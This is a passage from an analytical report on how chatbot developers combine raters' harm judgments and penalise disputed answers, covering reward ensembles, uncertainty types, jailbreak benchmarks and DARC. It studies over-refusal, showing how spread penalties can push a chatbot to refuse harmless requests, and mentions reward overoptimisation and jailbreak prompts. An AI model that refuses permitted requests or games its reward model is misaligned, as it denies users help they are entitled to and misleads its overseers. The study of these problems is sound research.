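A developer can also choose a jury that gives the verdict it wants. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exclude a relevant group, and that a company could use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try different juries.

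### The incentive to exaggerate

Once raters know how a system combines their scores, some can gain by misreporting. Suppose nine raters give a request an average harm score of 30 out of 100, the tenth thinks it deserves 60, and the chatbot refuses any request that averages above 35. If the tenth rater reports 60, the average is 33 and the chatbot answers, but reporting 100 would raise the average to 37 and make it refuse. A rater who wants the request answered can likewise give a score lower than they think it deserves.

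Taking the median score instead removes this incentive. If the median is below 60, raising a score from 60 to 100 doesn't change it. Majority votes between an answer and a refusal also give nobody a reason to lie. But both rules ignore how strongly people feel, which is what the average was supposed to capture. With three or more possible responses, such as a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal, majority voting no longer has this protection. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from voting theory, establishes that every fixed rule for choosing among three or more outcomes sometimes rewards misreporting, unless one person decides everything or some outcome can never win. (The median escapes the theorem when everyone has an ideal point on a single scale and likes outcomes less the further they are from it.)

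Jury learning could make exaggeration more effective. The model learns from a rater's 20 scores how that person would judge every future comment, so exaggerating those 20 affects every jury that person sits on. Jury learning takes the median across juries, but it averages the scores within each one, so extreme scores still affect the result. Raters could also misreport who they are, since jury seats depend on traits they state themselves. Paid raters who never use the chatbot have little reason to do either, but campaigners and users who give feedback may have strong reasons to.

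### Should the harm threshold depend on the user?

Instead of combining everyone's judgments, a system can let each user's own judgment decide. Barreto and colleagues describe a question where 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. Giving everyone the same response leaves about half of them dissatisfied, while a system that knows who is asking can satisfy everyone. Li and colleagues call the lack of user-specific safety standards a shortcoming of current AI systems. The argument for using each user's judgment is strongest when any harm falls on that user, as with swearing, dark humour or frank descriptions of illness.

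Personal thresholds can lead to more or fewer refusals, depending on the rule they replace. Suppose each rater in the ten-rater example asks the question, and the chatbot refuses only the three who call the answer harmful. It would have refused all ten under the any-objection rule and none under the average.

The predictions also have to be accurate. Suppose the system predicts each person's verdict correctly 70% of the time, the accuracy that Barreto and colleagues reached with ten comparisons. Out of every 100 users, it would refuse 21 of the 30 who object to the answer and 21 of the 70 who don't. Half of the refusals would go to people who wanted an answer, and 30 users would get the wrong response, the same number as if the chatbot had answered everyone. In general, personal thresholds satisfy more people than the majority's choice only if the predictions' accuracy exceeds the majority's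 share of users.

A person's ratings may also not show what that person wants when making a request, because raters judge requests from imagined strangers. Someone who thinks lock-picking guides are dangerous in general may still expect help after losing the key to a shed. A system that applied the person's general opinion to their own request would refuse something they consider acceptable.

The main argument against personal thresholds is that many harms fall on other people. A user's tolerance of bomb-making instructions is no reason to provide them, and the most tolerant users probably include those most likely to misuse them. Those users could answer the two to eight survey questions in whatever way gets them the most permissive treatment. Tolerance is also a poor guide to vulnerability, since a person in crisis may see nothing wrong with detailed questions about self-harm. Finally,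 personal thresholds require the company to keep a record of each user's moral and political views, or at least of choices that reveal them.

A developer could limit these risks by personalising only some of the judgment. Barreto and colleagues note that their design makes it easy to add hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety. The developer could then give serious harm to others the same weight for every user and let the weights on tone, offence and political content vary. It would still have to decide which harms get a fixed weight, and people disagree about that too.

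New users are also hard to predict because the system has no information about them. Poddar and colleagues suggest that a model could stop or refuse to answer when it can't reduce its uncertainty about a user's preferences, to protect against attempts to trick it. If a chatbot did this for every sensitive request, it would refuse people merely for being new. It could instead apply the general standard to new users until it has more data on them, since Poddar and colleagues' model predicted as well as an ordinary reward model when a user's example choices carried no information.

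## Does the predicted spread show disagreement or the model's own ignorance?

A reward model that lacks information about a response may predict a wide range of scores for it, even if raters would all judge it the same way. Suppose someone asks in Welsh how to move a beehive, and the training data contain almost no Welsh. Any Welsh speaker would call a sensible answer harmless, but the model has little basis for scoring it. A few hundred labelled Welsh conversations might remove most of the spread, because it comes from the model's uncertainty. Spread can also come from rater disagreement. If the model has learned from thousands of labelled answers about lock-picking, and 30% of raters objected to them, it can predict that share accurately, and more data won't change it.

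Technical papers call model uncertainty "epistemic" and the variation left in the data "aleatoric". Aleatoric variation includes careless labels as well as real differences of opinion.

### What a spread output and an ensemble measure

When a model outputs a spread, such as the standard deviation in a mean-and-variance model, training fits it to the variation in raters' choices. An ensemble's variance instead measures how much separately trained reward models differ in their scores for the same response. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty-aware reward models from ETH Zurich, classifies mean-and-variance models as capturing aleatoric uncertainty (variation in the data) and ensembles as capturing epistemic uncertainty (the model's own ignorance). The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) also treats the variance of a predicted score distribution as ambiguity in human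 data. But Zhou and colleagues interpret PRISM's similar widths as epistemic, so a paper's label for its spread doesn't reliably show which kind of uncertainty it measures.

For yes-or-no harm labels, a short calculation separates the two. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the objection rate that ensemble member *k* predicts, and let *p̄* be the average. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2$$

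The average before the plus sign measures the disagreement the members predict among raters, and the average after it measures how much the members differ from each other.

| Response | Five members' predictions | Average | Predicted disagreement | Variation between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-picking answer | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Beehive answer in Welsh | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

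If a developer keeps only the average of the members' predictions, the two answers look identical, with a 30% objection rate and a variance of 0.21. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes the general point that differences between members count as uncertainty about which model to trust if the developer will deploy one of them, but become part of the predicted spread if the developer deploys the average as a single model. A developer therefore has to keep each member's prediction to tell rater disagreement from the model's ignorance.

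### How developers build and use reward ensembles

In the simplest design, a developer trains several copies of a reward model with different random seeds, and sometimes on different resamples of the data. Full copies are expensive, so many teams use one language model and attach several small output layers, called heads. With *K* members, the score and the uncertainty of a response are the mean and standard deviation of the members' scores:

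$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

*RewardUQ* describes two additions to the training loss for heads. The first penalises each head for moving its weights away from their random starting values. Plentiful data still pull the heads towards similar scores, but where data are scarce, the heads stay near their different starting points and their scores differ. The second keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero. Comparisons constrain only the difference between scores, so without this term one head could score every response to a request ten points higher than another head does, and *u* would be large even if the two heads agreed on every comparison.

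Developers adopted ensembles to prevent overoptimisation, in which a chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model overrates. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the members' scores: using the average, using the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. When the system picked the best of many drafts, using the lowest score or subtracting the variance prevented overoptimisation, while averaging failed when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, those two methods also needed a small penalty for diverging from the starting model. The researchers used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters throughout, so their results show that the variance penalty helps against model error, but not how it affects responses that people disagree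 about.

Low variance doesn't prove that an ensemble is right. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) found that ensembles generalised better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the better ones had some exploitable errors, because all their members made similar mistakes. If every member has learned that "kill" signals harm, they will all give a low score to an answer about killing a frozen computer program, and the variance will stay near zero.

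Heads on a shared language model seem especially prone to this, since they differ only in their last layer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used three linear heads. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used ten heads, each with about 2,000 trainable parameters, on a model with roughly two billion parameters. The second paper concludes that differences between the heads reflect meaningful variance in learned preferences. But all ten heads learned from the same labels, so their differences don't necessarily match differences between people.

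The more recent *RewardUQ* examines the ensembles themselves. It counts a prediction as confident if the ranges *r̄* ± β*u* for the two responses don't overlap, where β sets the width. Methods score higher if they are confident in correct predictions and unconfident in wrong ones. Model size and initialisation affected the results most. Most earlier projects started from general language models and could have done better by starting from models already tuned to score responses.

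Some designs measure both kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) computes one variance across an ensemble of networks that estimate future reward and another across several human ratings of the same action. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) concerns models that score individual steps of reasoning. It combines ensemble variation with the model's uncertainty about each verdict and reports that the two are complementary, which suggests that they measure different things.

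### Does ensemble variance match human disagreement?

*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) directly compared the two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty shown in the table above, but for facial expressions in photographs rather than chatbot responses. The predicted disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.66 with people's actual disagreement (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order), compared with 0.59 for the variation between members. The difference is statistically clear but small. Unfamiliar images mainly raised the variation between members.

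Ensemble variance can follow human disagreement this closely without measuring it. If a model estimates an objection rate *p* from *n* relevant labels, the estimate's variance is about

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The variance of an estimated rejection rate is the variance among raters divided by the number of relevant labels, *n*. With ten labels, the standard error is 14 percentage points for an answer that 30% of people reject, but only 3 for one that 1% reject. Ensemble members therefore differ more on disputed responses, even when *n* is the same. So a correlation between ensemble variance and human disagreement doesn't show that the ensemble will still flag disputed responses once it has plenty of data.

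### Three ways to tell them apart

| Test | If the spread reflects rater disagreement | If it reflects model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Train on much more data | Stays about the same | Shrinks |
| Compare with raters the model never saw | Matches their standard deviation | Need not match |
| Score unfamiliar text that people agree about | Stays low | Rises |

To run the data test, a developer can train on 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels and record the spread for a fixed set of responses. By the formula above, going from ten relevant labels to 1,000 reduces the standard error for the lock-picking answer from 14 percentage points to 1.4, while the standard deviation of the raters' yes-or-no verdicts stays at 46 points. The result is informative only if the spread starts high, because an ensemble whose members share an error can have low variance even with few labels.

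The most direct test is to compare the spread with new raters' verdicts, and models can easily fail it. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, ran this test on 142,658 online comments with a recorded share of raters who called each one toxic. A cheap commercial model's confidence had a rank correlation of −0.04 with rater disagreement. For example, the model gave a 96% probability of toxicity to a comment that sarcastically thanked someone for demonstrating their lack of a functioning brain, while 59% of raters called it toxic. The model's answers barely changed over five runs, so repeating the question wouldn't have revealed the disagreement either.

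Yadav raised the correlation to 0.60 by asking the same model about six narrower categories, such as threats and insults, and measuring how undecided it was on each. The gain depends on the model and the sample. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the AUROC for detecting disputed comments rose only from 0.56 to 0.61, and specialist toxicity models did better with their ordinary confidence. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, found correlations from 0.24 to 0.55 for single models and a modest improvement from comparing the predictions of several similarly accurate models.

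Training on disagreement labels helps a model predict how much annotators disagree. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tests a model that predicts concepts in text. The model's estimates of disagreement had a correlation of 0.79 with actual disagreement when it was trained on these labels and 0.52 when it wasn't. Its separate measure of model uncertainty hardly changed.

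A developer should check the average verdict along with the spread, since opposite verdicts can have the same variance, as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out. DICES-350 and PluriHarms are better than ordinary preference data for testing predicted spread because they have about 100 raters per item. A developer could split each item's raters in half and measure how well one half's spread predicts the other's, which would show how high a model could score.

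The test on unfamiliar text needs responses that people find plainly acceptable but that are rare in the training data, such as the beehive advice in Welsh. Raters still have to judge these responses, because people can disagree about unfamiliar text too. A spread output may also fail this test. Training doesn't constrain the standard deviation it predicts for text unlike its training data, so the prediction could be too wide or too narrow. Training several mean-and-variance models and comparing their means would at least show that their predictions on such text are unreliable.

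### How DARC checked its stand-in for disagreement

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, compared a predicted spread with human ratings. DARC is a method for choosing among a chatbot's draft responses while avoiding divisive ones. When several human ratings aren't available, a language model rewrites each draft several times without changing its meaning, and one reward model scores every version. DARC uses the standard deviation of those scores as a proxy for disagreement, rather than an ensemble or a reward model that outputs a spread directly.

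The stand-in contains some information about disagreement between people. Five people rated one response to each prompt from 0 to 10, and the stand-in's rank correlation with the standard deviation of their ratings was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.70. With only five raters, even a perfect measure would have a correlation below 1. The correlation fell to 0.41 after Zou and colleagues controlled for the response's length and average reward. Of the 100 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement, 64 were also among the 100 that people disputed most, compared with 20 expected by chance.

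Variation in the reward model's scores across rewrites did not always match rater disagreement. One prompt asks what position you are in if you overtake the second person in a race. People agreed about the correct answer, but the score changed sharply with the wording. The test failed here because the reward model is sensitive to style. In the opposite case, a probability answer broke off before the final number. Raters disagreed about how much that mattered, but the reward model scored every rewrite about the same.

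Some of the reported figures can't be right. The list of mismatches gives human standard deviations between 0.012 and 0.033 for four prompts, but five whole-number ratings can't produce a standard deviation between 0 and 0.4. The stand-in's value for the race riddle is 3.195 in the discussion and 1.195 in the list.

A bigger limitation is that the check compares responses to different prompts, whereas DARC chooses between responses to the same prompt. The stand-in could give high scores to divisive topics such as gun control without indicating which answer divides people less. Choosing between an answer and a refusal depends on that second comparison. The ratings also covered overall satisfaction rather than harm. Zou and colleagues mention reward ensembles as another possible stand-in, but report this check only for the rewrites.

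Zou and colleagues' theory also combines disagreement with ignorance. Part of it derives the penalty from the error in estimating a response's average rating, and that error shrinks as ratings accumulate. Going from five ratings to 500 would cut this penalty to a tenth. They acknowledge this, and argue that penalising spread still makes sense because high variance often signals real disagreement. This argument holds only if the measure of spread still shows disagreement when there is plenty of data.

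### Could penalising ignorance favour refusals?

Refusals are formulaic, so a reward model's training data probably includes "I can't help with that" as a response to thousands of different requests. A useful answer to an unusual question may resemble little in that data. The scores from an ensemble of reward models might then vary little for the refusal and a lot for the answer, even if every rater would accept the answer.

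Suppose the beehive answer has an average score of 0.5 and an ensemble standard deviation of 0.4, while the refusal has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The developer subtracts λ times the standard deviation from each. The refusal wins if

$$\lambda > \frac{0.5 - 0}{0.4 - 0.05} \approx 1.43$$

At λ = 2, the answer scores −0.3 and the refusal −0.1, so the chatbot refuses to explain how to move a beehive. A penalty on the raters' actual disagreement would leave the answer's score at 0.5, because nobody disagrees.

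The hypothesis that penalizing variation among ensemble members' scores favors refusing unusual requests may be wrong, because a reward model scores the response together with the request, so an unusual request can make the refusal's score uncertain too. If the members' scores vary equally for every response to that request, the penalty lowers the scores of the answer and the refusal by the same amount. Refusing is most likely to gain an advantage when the score measures only harm, since a polite refusal is harmless whatever the question. If the score also includes helpfulness, the members' scores for a refusal might vary because it is unclear whether refusing was justified.

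A developer could test the hypothesis with requests that a large panel unanimously considers acceptable to answer, half on common topics and half on rare ones. If penalising the model's ignorance favours refusals, raising λ should increase refusals mainly on the rare topics. Adding labelled answers on those topics and retraining the ensemble should then reduce those refusals, which wouldn't happen if the spread came from raters who object.

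## Does penalising disputed answers add to refusals?

A spread penalty lowers a response's reward when raters' judgments of it vary. Developers who use one want the chatbot to avoid responses that a minority would find harmful, even if most people would accept them. But if nobody objects to the refusal, the penalty lowers only the answer's reward. Penalising a model's ignorance could have the same effect, as with the Welsh beehive question, but here the spread is real because some raters object to the answer.

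### Three cautious scores

The simplest penalty subtracts *k* standard deviations from the average score, giving μ − *k*σ. In the ten-rater example with a harm weight of 1, seven raters give the answer a total of 0.5 and the three objectors give it −0.5. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.46, all of which comes from the harm labels. Every rater gives the refusal 0, so the answer scores higher than the refusal only while *k* is below 0.44.

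After training, the refusal rate rises steeply as *k* passes that threshold. With a divergence coefficient of 0.05 and a starting policy that is equally likely to refuse or answer, the trained policy refuses 2% of the time when *k* is 0, 42% when it is 0.4, 64% when it is 0.5 and more than 99% when it is 1.

A second option is to score a response by a low quantile. The 10% quantile is the lowest score with at least 10% of raters' scores at or below it. The answer's quantile is −0.5 for any level up to 30% and 0.5 above that. Scoring by the median matches the majority rule, and scoring by a quantile near 0% approaches the any-objection rule. For a bell curve, scoring by a low quantile is the same as subtracting a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean, 1.28 for the 10% quantile and 2.33 for the 1% quantile. If a reward model fitted a bell curve to the ten raters' scores, the answer's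 1% quantile would be −0.87, lower than any rater's score.

The third option is the entropic value, which Zou and colleagues use in DARC, their method for choosing among draft responses:

$$V = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\theta R}\right]$$

Here *R* is a rater's score and θ sets the degree of caution. *V* is close to the average when θ is near zero and approaches the lowest score as θ grows. For small θ, *V* is roughly μ − θσ²/2, which penalises the variance instead of the standard deviation. With θ = 1, the answer scores 0.08, still higher than the refusal. The refusal scores higher once θ exceeds 1.69.

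The entropic value can also be read as a worst case. It is the lowest value, over all reweightings of the raters, of their average plus a penalty for departing from the original weights. With θ = 1, the worst reweighting gives the three objectors 54% of the weight. Using this value makes sense for a developer who suspects that its raters object less often than the people its chatbot will affect.

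The three scores treat rare objections very differently. The table shows how much each score deducts from an answer when raters can only label it harmful or not harmful.

| Raters who object | Average | Entropic value, θ = 1 | Average minus one standard deviation | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1 |
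| 50% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

An answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 scores below the refusal once the deduction passes 0.5. Under the average, that happens when 50% of raters object. The threshold is 38% under the entropic value, 15% under the average minus one standard deviation, and 1% under the 1% quantile.

Subtracting the standard deviation also makes an answer that 90% of raters call harmful score worse than one that all of them call harmful, because unanimous ratings have no spread. The entropic value and the quantile don't have this defect.

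A spread penalty also gives raters more reason to exaggerate. In the earlier example, a rater who reported 100 instead of 60 raised the average harm score by 4 points. If the developer adds one standard deviation to the average, the same exaggeration raises the result by 16 points, from 42 to 58.

### When the penalty favours answering

For any answer and refusal, the answer has the higher penalised score if

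$$\mu_{\text{answer}} - \mu_{\text{refusal}} > k\,(\sigma_{\text{answer}} - \sigma_{\text{refusal}})$$

The penalty favours the answer or the refusal, whichever has scores that vary less, and has no effect when they vary equally. The same rule holds for a quantile if both sets of scores follow bell curves.

A refusal can be the more disputed response. Suppose ten raters judge the overall quality of two responses to a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. All ten score a plain, correct answer 0.5. Six approve of a cautious refusal and score it 1, while four think it leaves someone at risk and score it 0. The refusal has the higher average, 0.6, but its standard deviation is 0.49. The chatbot refuses if there is no penalty, but answers if *k* is above 0.20.

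A penalty for disagreement can count against a refusal only if the score reflects what people lose when the chatbot refuses. If raters score only harm and all give a polite refusal the top mark, their scores don't vary, so the penalty can never lower the refusal's score. The instructions to raters therefore matter as much as the formula. Raters in MultiPref, who judged which response was better overall, often disagreed about refusals.

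The effect on refusals also depends on whether the developer penalises the spread of the harm score or of the total. In the ten-rater example, everyone gives the answer the same helpfulness score, but people who object to an answer may also find it useless. Suppose the three objectors give it a helpfulness of 0 and the other seven give it 0.71, which leaves the average at 0.5. The total still averages 0.2, but its standard deviation rises from 0.46 to 0.79 because it in effect counts the objectors' dissatisfaction twice, and the refusal now scores higher once *k* exceeds 0.25.

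### The jailbreak experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a low quantile on jailbreaks, prompts worded to make a chatbot do something it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of label might therefore predict a wide range of scores for a response that is helpful but harmful, and using a low quantile of those scores would penalise the response.

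The researchers first trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, but these made the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness hard to see. Provocative prompts came mostly with harm labels and ordinary prompts with helpfulness labels, so a reward model could predict from the prompt which standard applied. To remove that clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard as the original rater, the two agreed 63% of the time.

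The test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, with one safe and one jailbroken response in each pair. ChatGPT and Claude had written the responses for an earlier study, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the jailbroken response the higher score. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, on ordinary prompts, the model gave the higher score to the response that raters had called more helpful.

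| Reward model | Training labels | Scored by | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | – | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | – | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | – | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | Average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | Average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
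| Categorical | Both | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Switching the categorical model to the 1% quantile cut the number of pairs it ranked the wrong way from 60 to 25, with no change in helpfulness accuracy. But before the switch, the distributional models did worse than the ordinary reward model trained on the same labels, which got 47 pairs wrong. After the switch, the categorical model made 22 fewer errors than the ordinary model but was two points less accurate on helpfulness. The mean-and-variance model made only nine fewer errors, a difference that could easily be chance with 187 pairs.

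One prompt was a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The ordinary reward model scored the article above a refusal. The mean-and-variance model also gave the article a higher average, but with a larger standard deviation, so the refusal had the higher 1% quantile. That quantile is 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so a refusal scores higher whenever the answer's standard deviation exceeds the refusal's by more than 43% of the gap between their averages.

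The experiment is good evidence that a low quantile can catch responses on which two standards conflict. It is much weaker evidence about disagreement between raters who apply the same standard, because the spread came from mixing two kinds of label, and a language model produced half of the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who recorded which standard each label used could train two separate reward models and combine them openly. They argue that their method is useful when nobody recorded the standard, for instance because raters read the instructions differently.

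The two measures also leave out the requests that matter for over-refusal. Preferring the safe response was correct in all 187 pairs, so a reward model that always favoured refusing would have had a perfect jailbreak rate. Helpfulness accuracy was meant to catch this failure, but most of its prompts were harmless questions or requests for assistance. A penalty that lowers the scores of two ordinary answers by similar amounts leaves their order unchanged. A reward model could therefore keep its 66.2% accuracy and still rank a refusal above a good answer on every borderline question.

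Penalising disputed answers may add some refusals. To a reward model, an acceptable question about killing a frozen program may look much like a jailbreak, because the predicted spread of scores is wide for a useful answer and narrow for a bland refusal. Moving to the 1% quantile corrected a net 58% of the categorical model's errors on jailbreaks (35 of 60). If it reversed the ranking as often on acceptable borderline requests that the model had been ready to answer, it would turn more than half of those answers into refusals. The experiment didn't test this, but a developer could easily do so by pairing each XSTest prompt with a good answer and a refusal, then counting how often the refusal scores higher at the 1% quantile. The developer would also have to train a chatbot on the cautious scores to see whether it refused more, since the experiment only scored existing responses.

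### Caution across a set of reward functions

Another method takes a low quantile across several complete reward functions instead of across one response's predicted scores. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, built a set of Pareto-optimal reward functions and ran the same jailbreak test. A reward function is Pareto-optimal if no other function matches all the comparisons it matches plus at least one more. Functions that reflect different people's preferences can all be Pareto-optimal, because each matches some comparisons that the others do not.

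The method, POPL, takes a trained reward model and creates many versions of its last layer. In each round, it shuffles the raters' comparisons and goes through them in order. At each comparison, it discards the versions that rank the pair differently from the rater, unless that would discard them all, and it selects the version left at the end. When two comparisons conflict, the earlier one takes priority, so different shuffles select versions with different priorities. After many rounds, POPL makes small random changes to the selected versions and repeats the process. This takes less than an hour on one graphics processor for a model with seven billion parameters.

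The advantage of complete functions is that each one represents the same point of view across responses. Suppose a conversation contains two answers, and three of ten raters object to each. The average harm is 0.6 objections per rater whether the same three people object twice or six different people object once. But the standard deviation is 0.92 in the first case and 0.49 in the second, because some raters find both answers harmful only in the first case. A model that predicts a separate distribution for each answer can't distinguish these cases. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say this limitation matters for tasks with several steps but not for scoring a single response, which is what the jailbreak test does.

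| Set of reward functions | Scored by | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPL | Average | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL | 10% quantile | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| Bayesian REx | Average | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| Bayesian REx | 10% quantile | 27.8% | 50.4% |

Most of POPL's improvement came without caution. Its average score got 33 of the 187 pairs wrong, against 47 for the ordinary reward model, and using the quantile removed only five more errors. The cautious versions of POPL and the categorical model differ by three pairs, which is too few to rank one above the other, and they used different quantiles.

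Cautious scoring failed badly with Bayesian REx, an older method that samples many reward functions according to how well each explains the data under the Bradley–Terry model. Using the quantile corrected only one pair and reduced helpfulness accuracy to roughly chance. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley–Terry assumption, which handles conflicting preferences poorly. Another likely reason is that Bayesian REx assumes there is one true reward function, so the spread of its samples measures uncertainty about that function more than disagreement between raters. Under either explanation, penalising the wrong kind of spread can leave a reward model unable to recognise helpful answers without making it any safer.

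Like the original experiment, POPL's language-model test includes no acceptable borderline requests. Its low jailbreak rates could therefore reflect better judgment of harm or a general preference for refusals, and the helpfulness comparisons don't show which.

### DARC and its risk budget

DARC applies caution when the chatbot responds, so the developer doesn't have to retrain anything. In the automated tests, Zou and colleagues had a chatbot write 16 drafts for each prompt and a reward model score several rewrites of every draft, the stand-in for disagreement described earlier. They compare three rules for choosing a draft:

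- Plain DARC picks the draft with the highest entropic value.
- The risk-budget version first computes each draft's risk premium, its average score minus its entropic value. It discards drafts whose premium exceeds a budget and picks the best of the rest. If every draft exceeds the budget, it considers all of them again.
- The near-tie version keeps every draft whose entropic value is within a set tolerance of the best, then picks the one with the smallest standard deviation.

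In the ten-rater example with θ = 1, the answer's risk premium is its average of 0.2 minus its entropic value of 0.08, which is 0.12. A fixed budget of 0.15 would allow the answer, and a budget of 0.10 would exclude it. The experiments used a relative budget, which allowed only the drafts with the lowest quarter of premiums in each batch. This can exclude a draft that few people dispute if enough other drafts in the batch have lower premiums. For example, if 12 drafts are answers like the one above and four are refusals, the refusals make up the lowest quarter and the chatbot refuses.

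The near-tie version can also select a refusal when the answer has a slightly higher entropic value. Here the difference is only 0.08, so any tolerance above that counts the two as tied, and the refusal wins because its scores don't vary. All of the rules can select a refusal only if one is among the drafts, but if each draft has a 5% chance of being a refusal, 56% of batches of 16 contain at least one.

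The setting θ = 1 was far more cautious in the automated tests than in the ten-rater example, where scores differ by at most one point. For drafts chosen by ordinary selection, the standard deviation of scores across rewrites averaged 3.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the chatbot and prompts. Each draft had nine scores, so its entropic value could be at most ln 9, or about 2.2 points, above the lowest score. DARC therefore came close to ranking drafts by their lowest-scoring rewrite.

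People then rated the chosen responses from 0 to 10. The table covers the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, and its last column gives the average rating on the worst tenth of those. Regularised best-of-K, one of the competing methods, favours drafts to which the chatbot assigns a high probability.

| Selection rule | Average rating | Standard deviation between raters | Worst tenth of prompts |
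|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Regularised best-of-K | 7.95 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| DARC, risk budget | 8.11 | 0.65 | 7.35 |
| DARC, near ties | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

Across all prompts, the near-tie version raised the average rating from 7.56 to 8.08 and lowered the standard deviation from 0.67 to 0.55. It also reduced disagreement when the drafts came from chatbots that the researchers had trained to tolerate mislabelled comparisons.

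The higher average ratings are surprising. If a system knew the true average rating of every draft, picking the highest would maximise average satisfaction, and a spread penalty could not increase it. The gain suggests that the scores used for selection were unreliable and that DARC helped partly by avoiding drafts whose scores were too high. This benefit has more to do with scoring errors than with respect for a dissenting minority. In the automated tests, where the same reward model chose and judged the drafts, the near-tie version lowered the average score slightly, for example from 4.53 to 4.46.

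Some of the fall in disagreement may be regression to the mean. In one of Zou and colleagues' definitions, disputed prompts are those where people's ratings of the ordinary rule's response varied most. With five raters, some of those ratings would have been scattered by chance, and almost any replacement response would look less divisive. The comparison with regularised best-of-K is fairer because that method also replaces the ordinary rule's response. In that comparison, the near-tie version's advantage is 0.65 against 0.81.

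The paper's combined score, the average rating minus about two standard deviations, also contains an error. On the disputed prompts, the formula gives 6.70 for plain DARC and 7.04 for the near-tie version, but the paper reports 7.00 and 7.34. Both corrected scores are still higher than the 6.33 for regularised best-of-K.

The main results cover ratings, disagreement, poor outcomes and response length, but not refusals, so length is only an indirect check. On the prompts with the most variable scores, average response length under the near-tie version was within two tokens (word fragments) of the average under ordinary selection in all four comparisons. In one of these, with one chatbot on one benchmark, both averages were 382 tokens. If 20-token refusals had replaced 10% of those answers, the average would have fallen by about 36 tokens. A large shift to short refusals is therefore unlikely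 on these prompts, although the paper gives a limit of 320 new tokens per draft, so the counts may include something besides the response. The prompts also come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which test general assistance, and most of their requests give little reason for refusal.

### Severe and irreversible harms

The strongest argument for a spread penalty is that some harms cannot be undone. A developer can correct a chatbot that wrongly refuses a chemistry question, so that the next person who asks gets an answer, but cannot withdraw instructions for making a nerve agent once the chatbot has given them. A developer might reasonably give up many useful answers to avoid one such mistake, and if 30% of informed raters objected to an answer, that would be a good reason to withhold it.

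However, severity alone doesn't require a penalty on spread, because the average already reflects severity if raters can report how bad the harm would be. Suppose the three objectors in the ten-rater example could grade the harm instead of just saying yes. If they foresee a catastrophe and give it −100, the answer's average is −29.5 and the chatbot refuses even without a penalty. If they dislike the tone and give it −0.2, the average is 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the chatbot still answers with *k* at 2.33. Yes-or-no labels record both objections as −1, so the penalty is the same for both.

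Comparisons have a similar problem, since the Borda count doesn't depend on how strong people's preferences are. A spread penalty can restore some of the weight of a severe objection, but it gives the same extra weight to mild objections that divide people.

The penalty also has little effect on the most serious requests. Nearly everyone would call instructions for a nerve agent harmful, so there is little disagreement to penalise and the average score already favours refusing. The penalty changes decisions mainly when raters are divided and the average scores for answering and refusing are close. Many of those requests involve offence, politics or frank language, where a mistake can usually be reversed.

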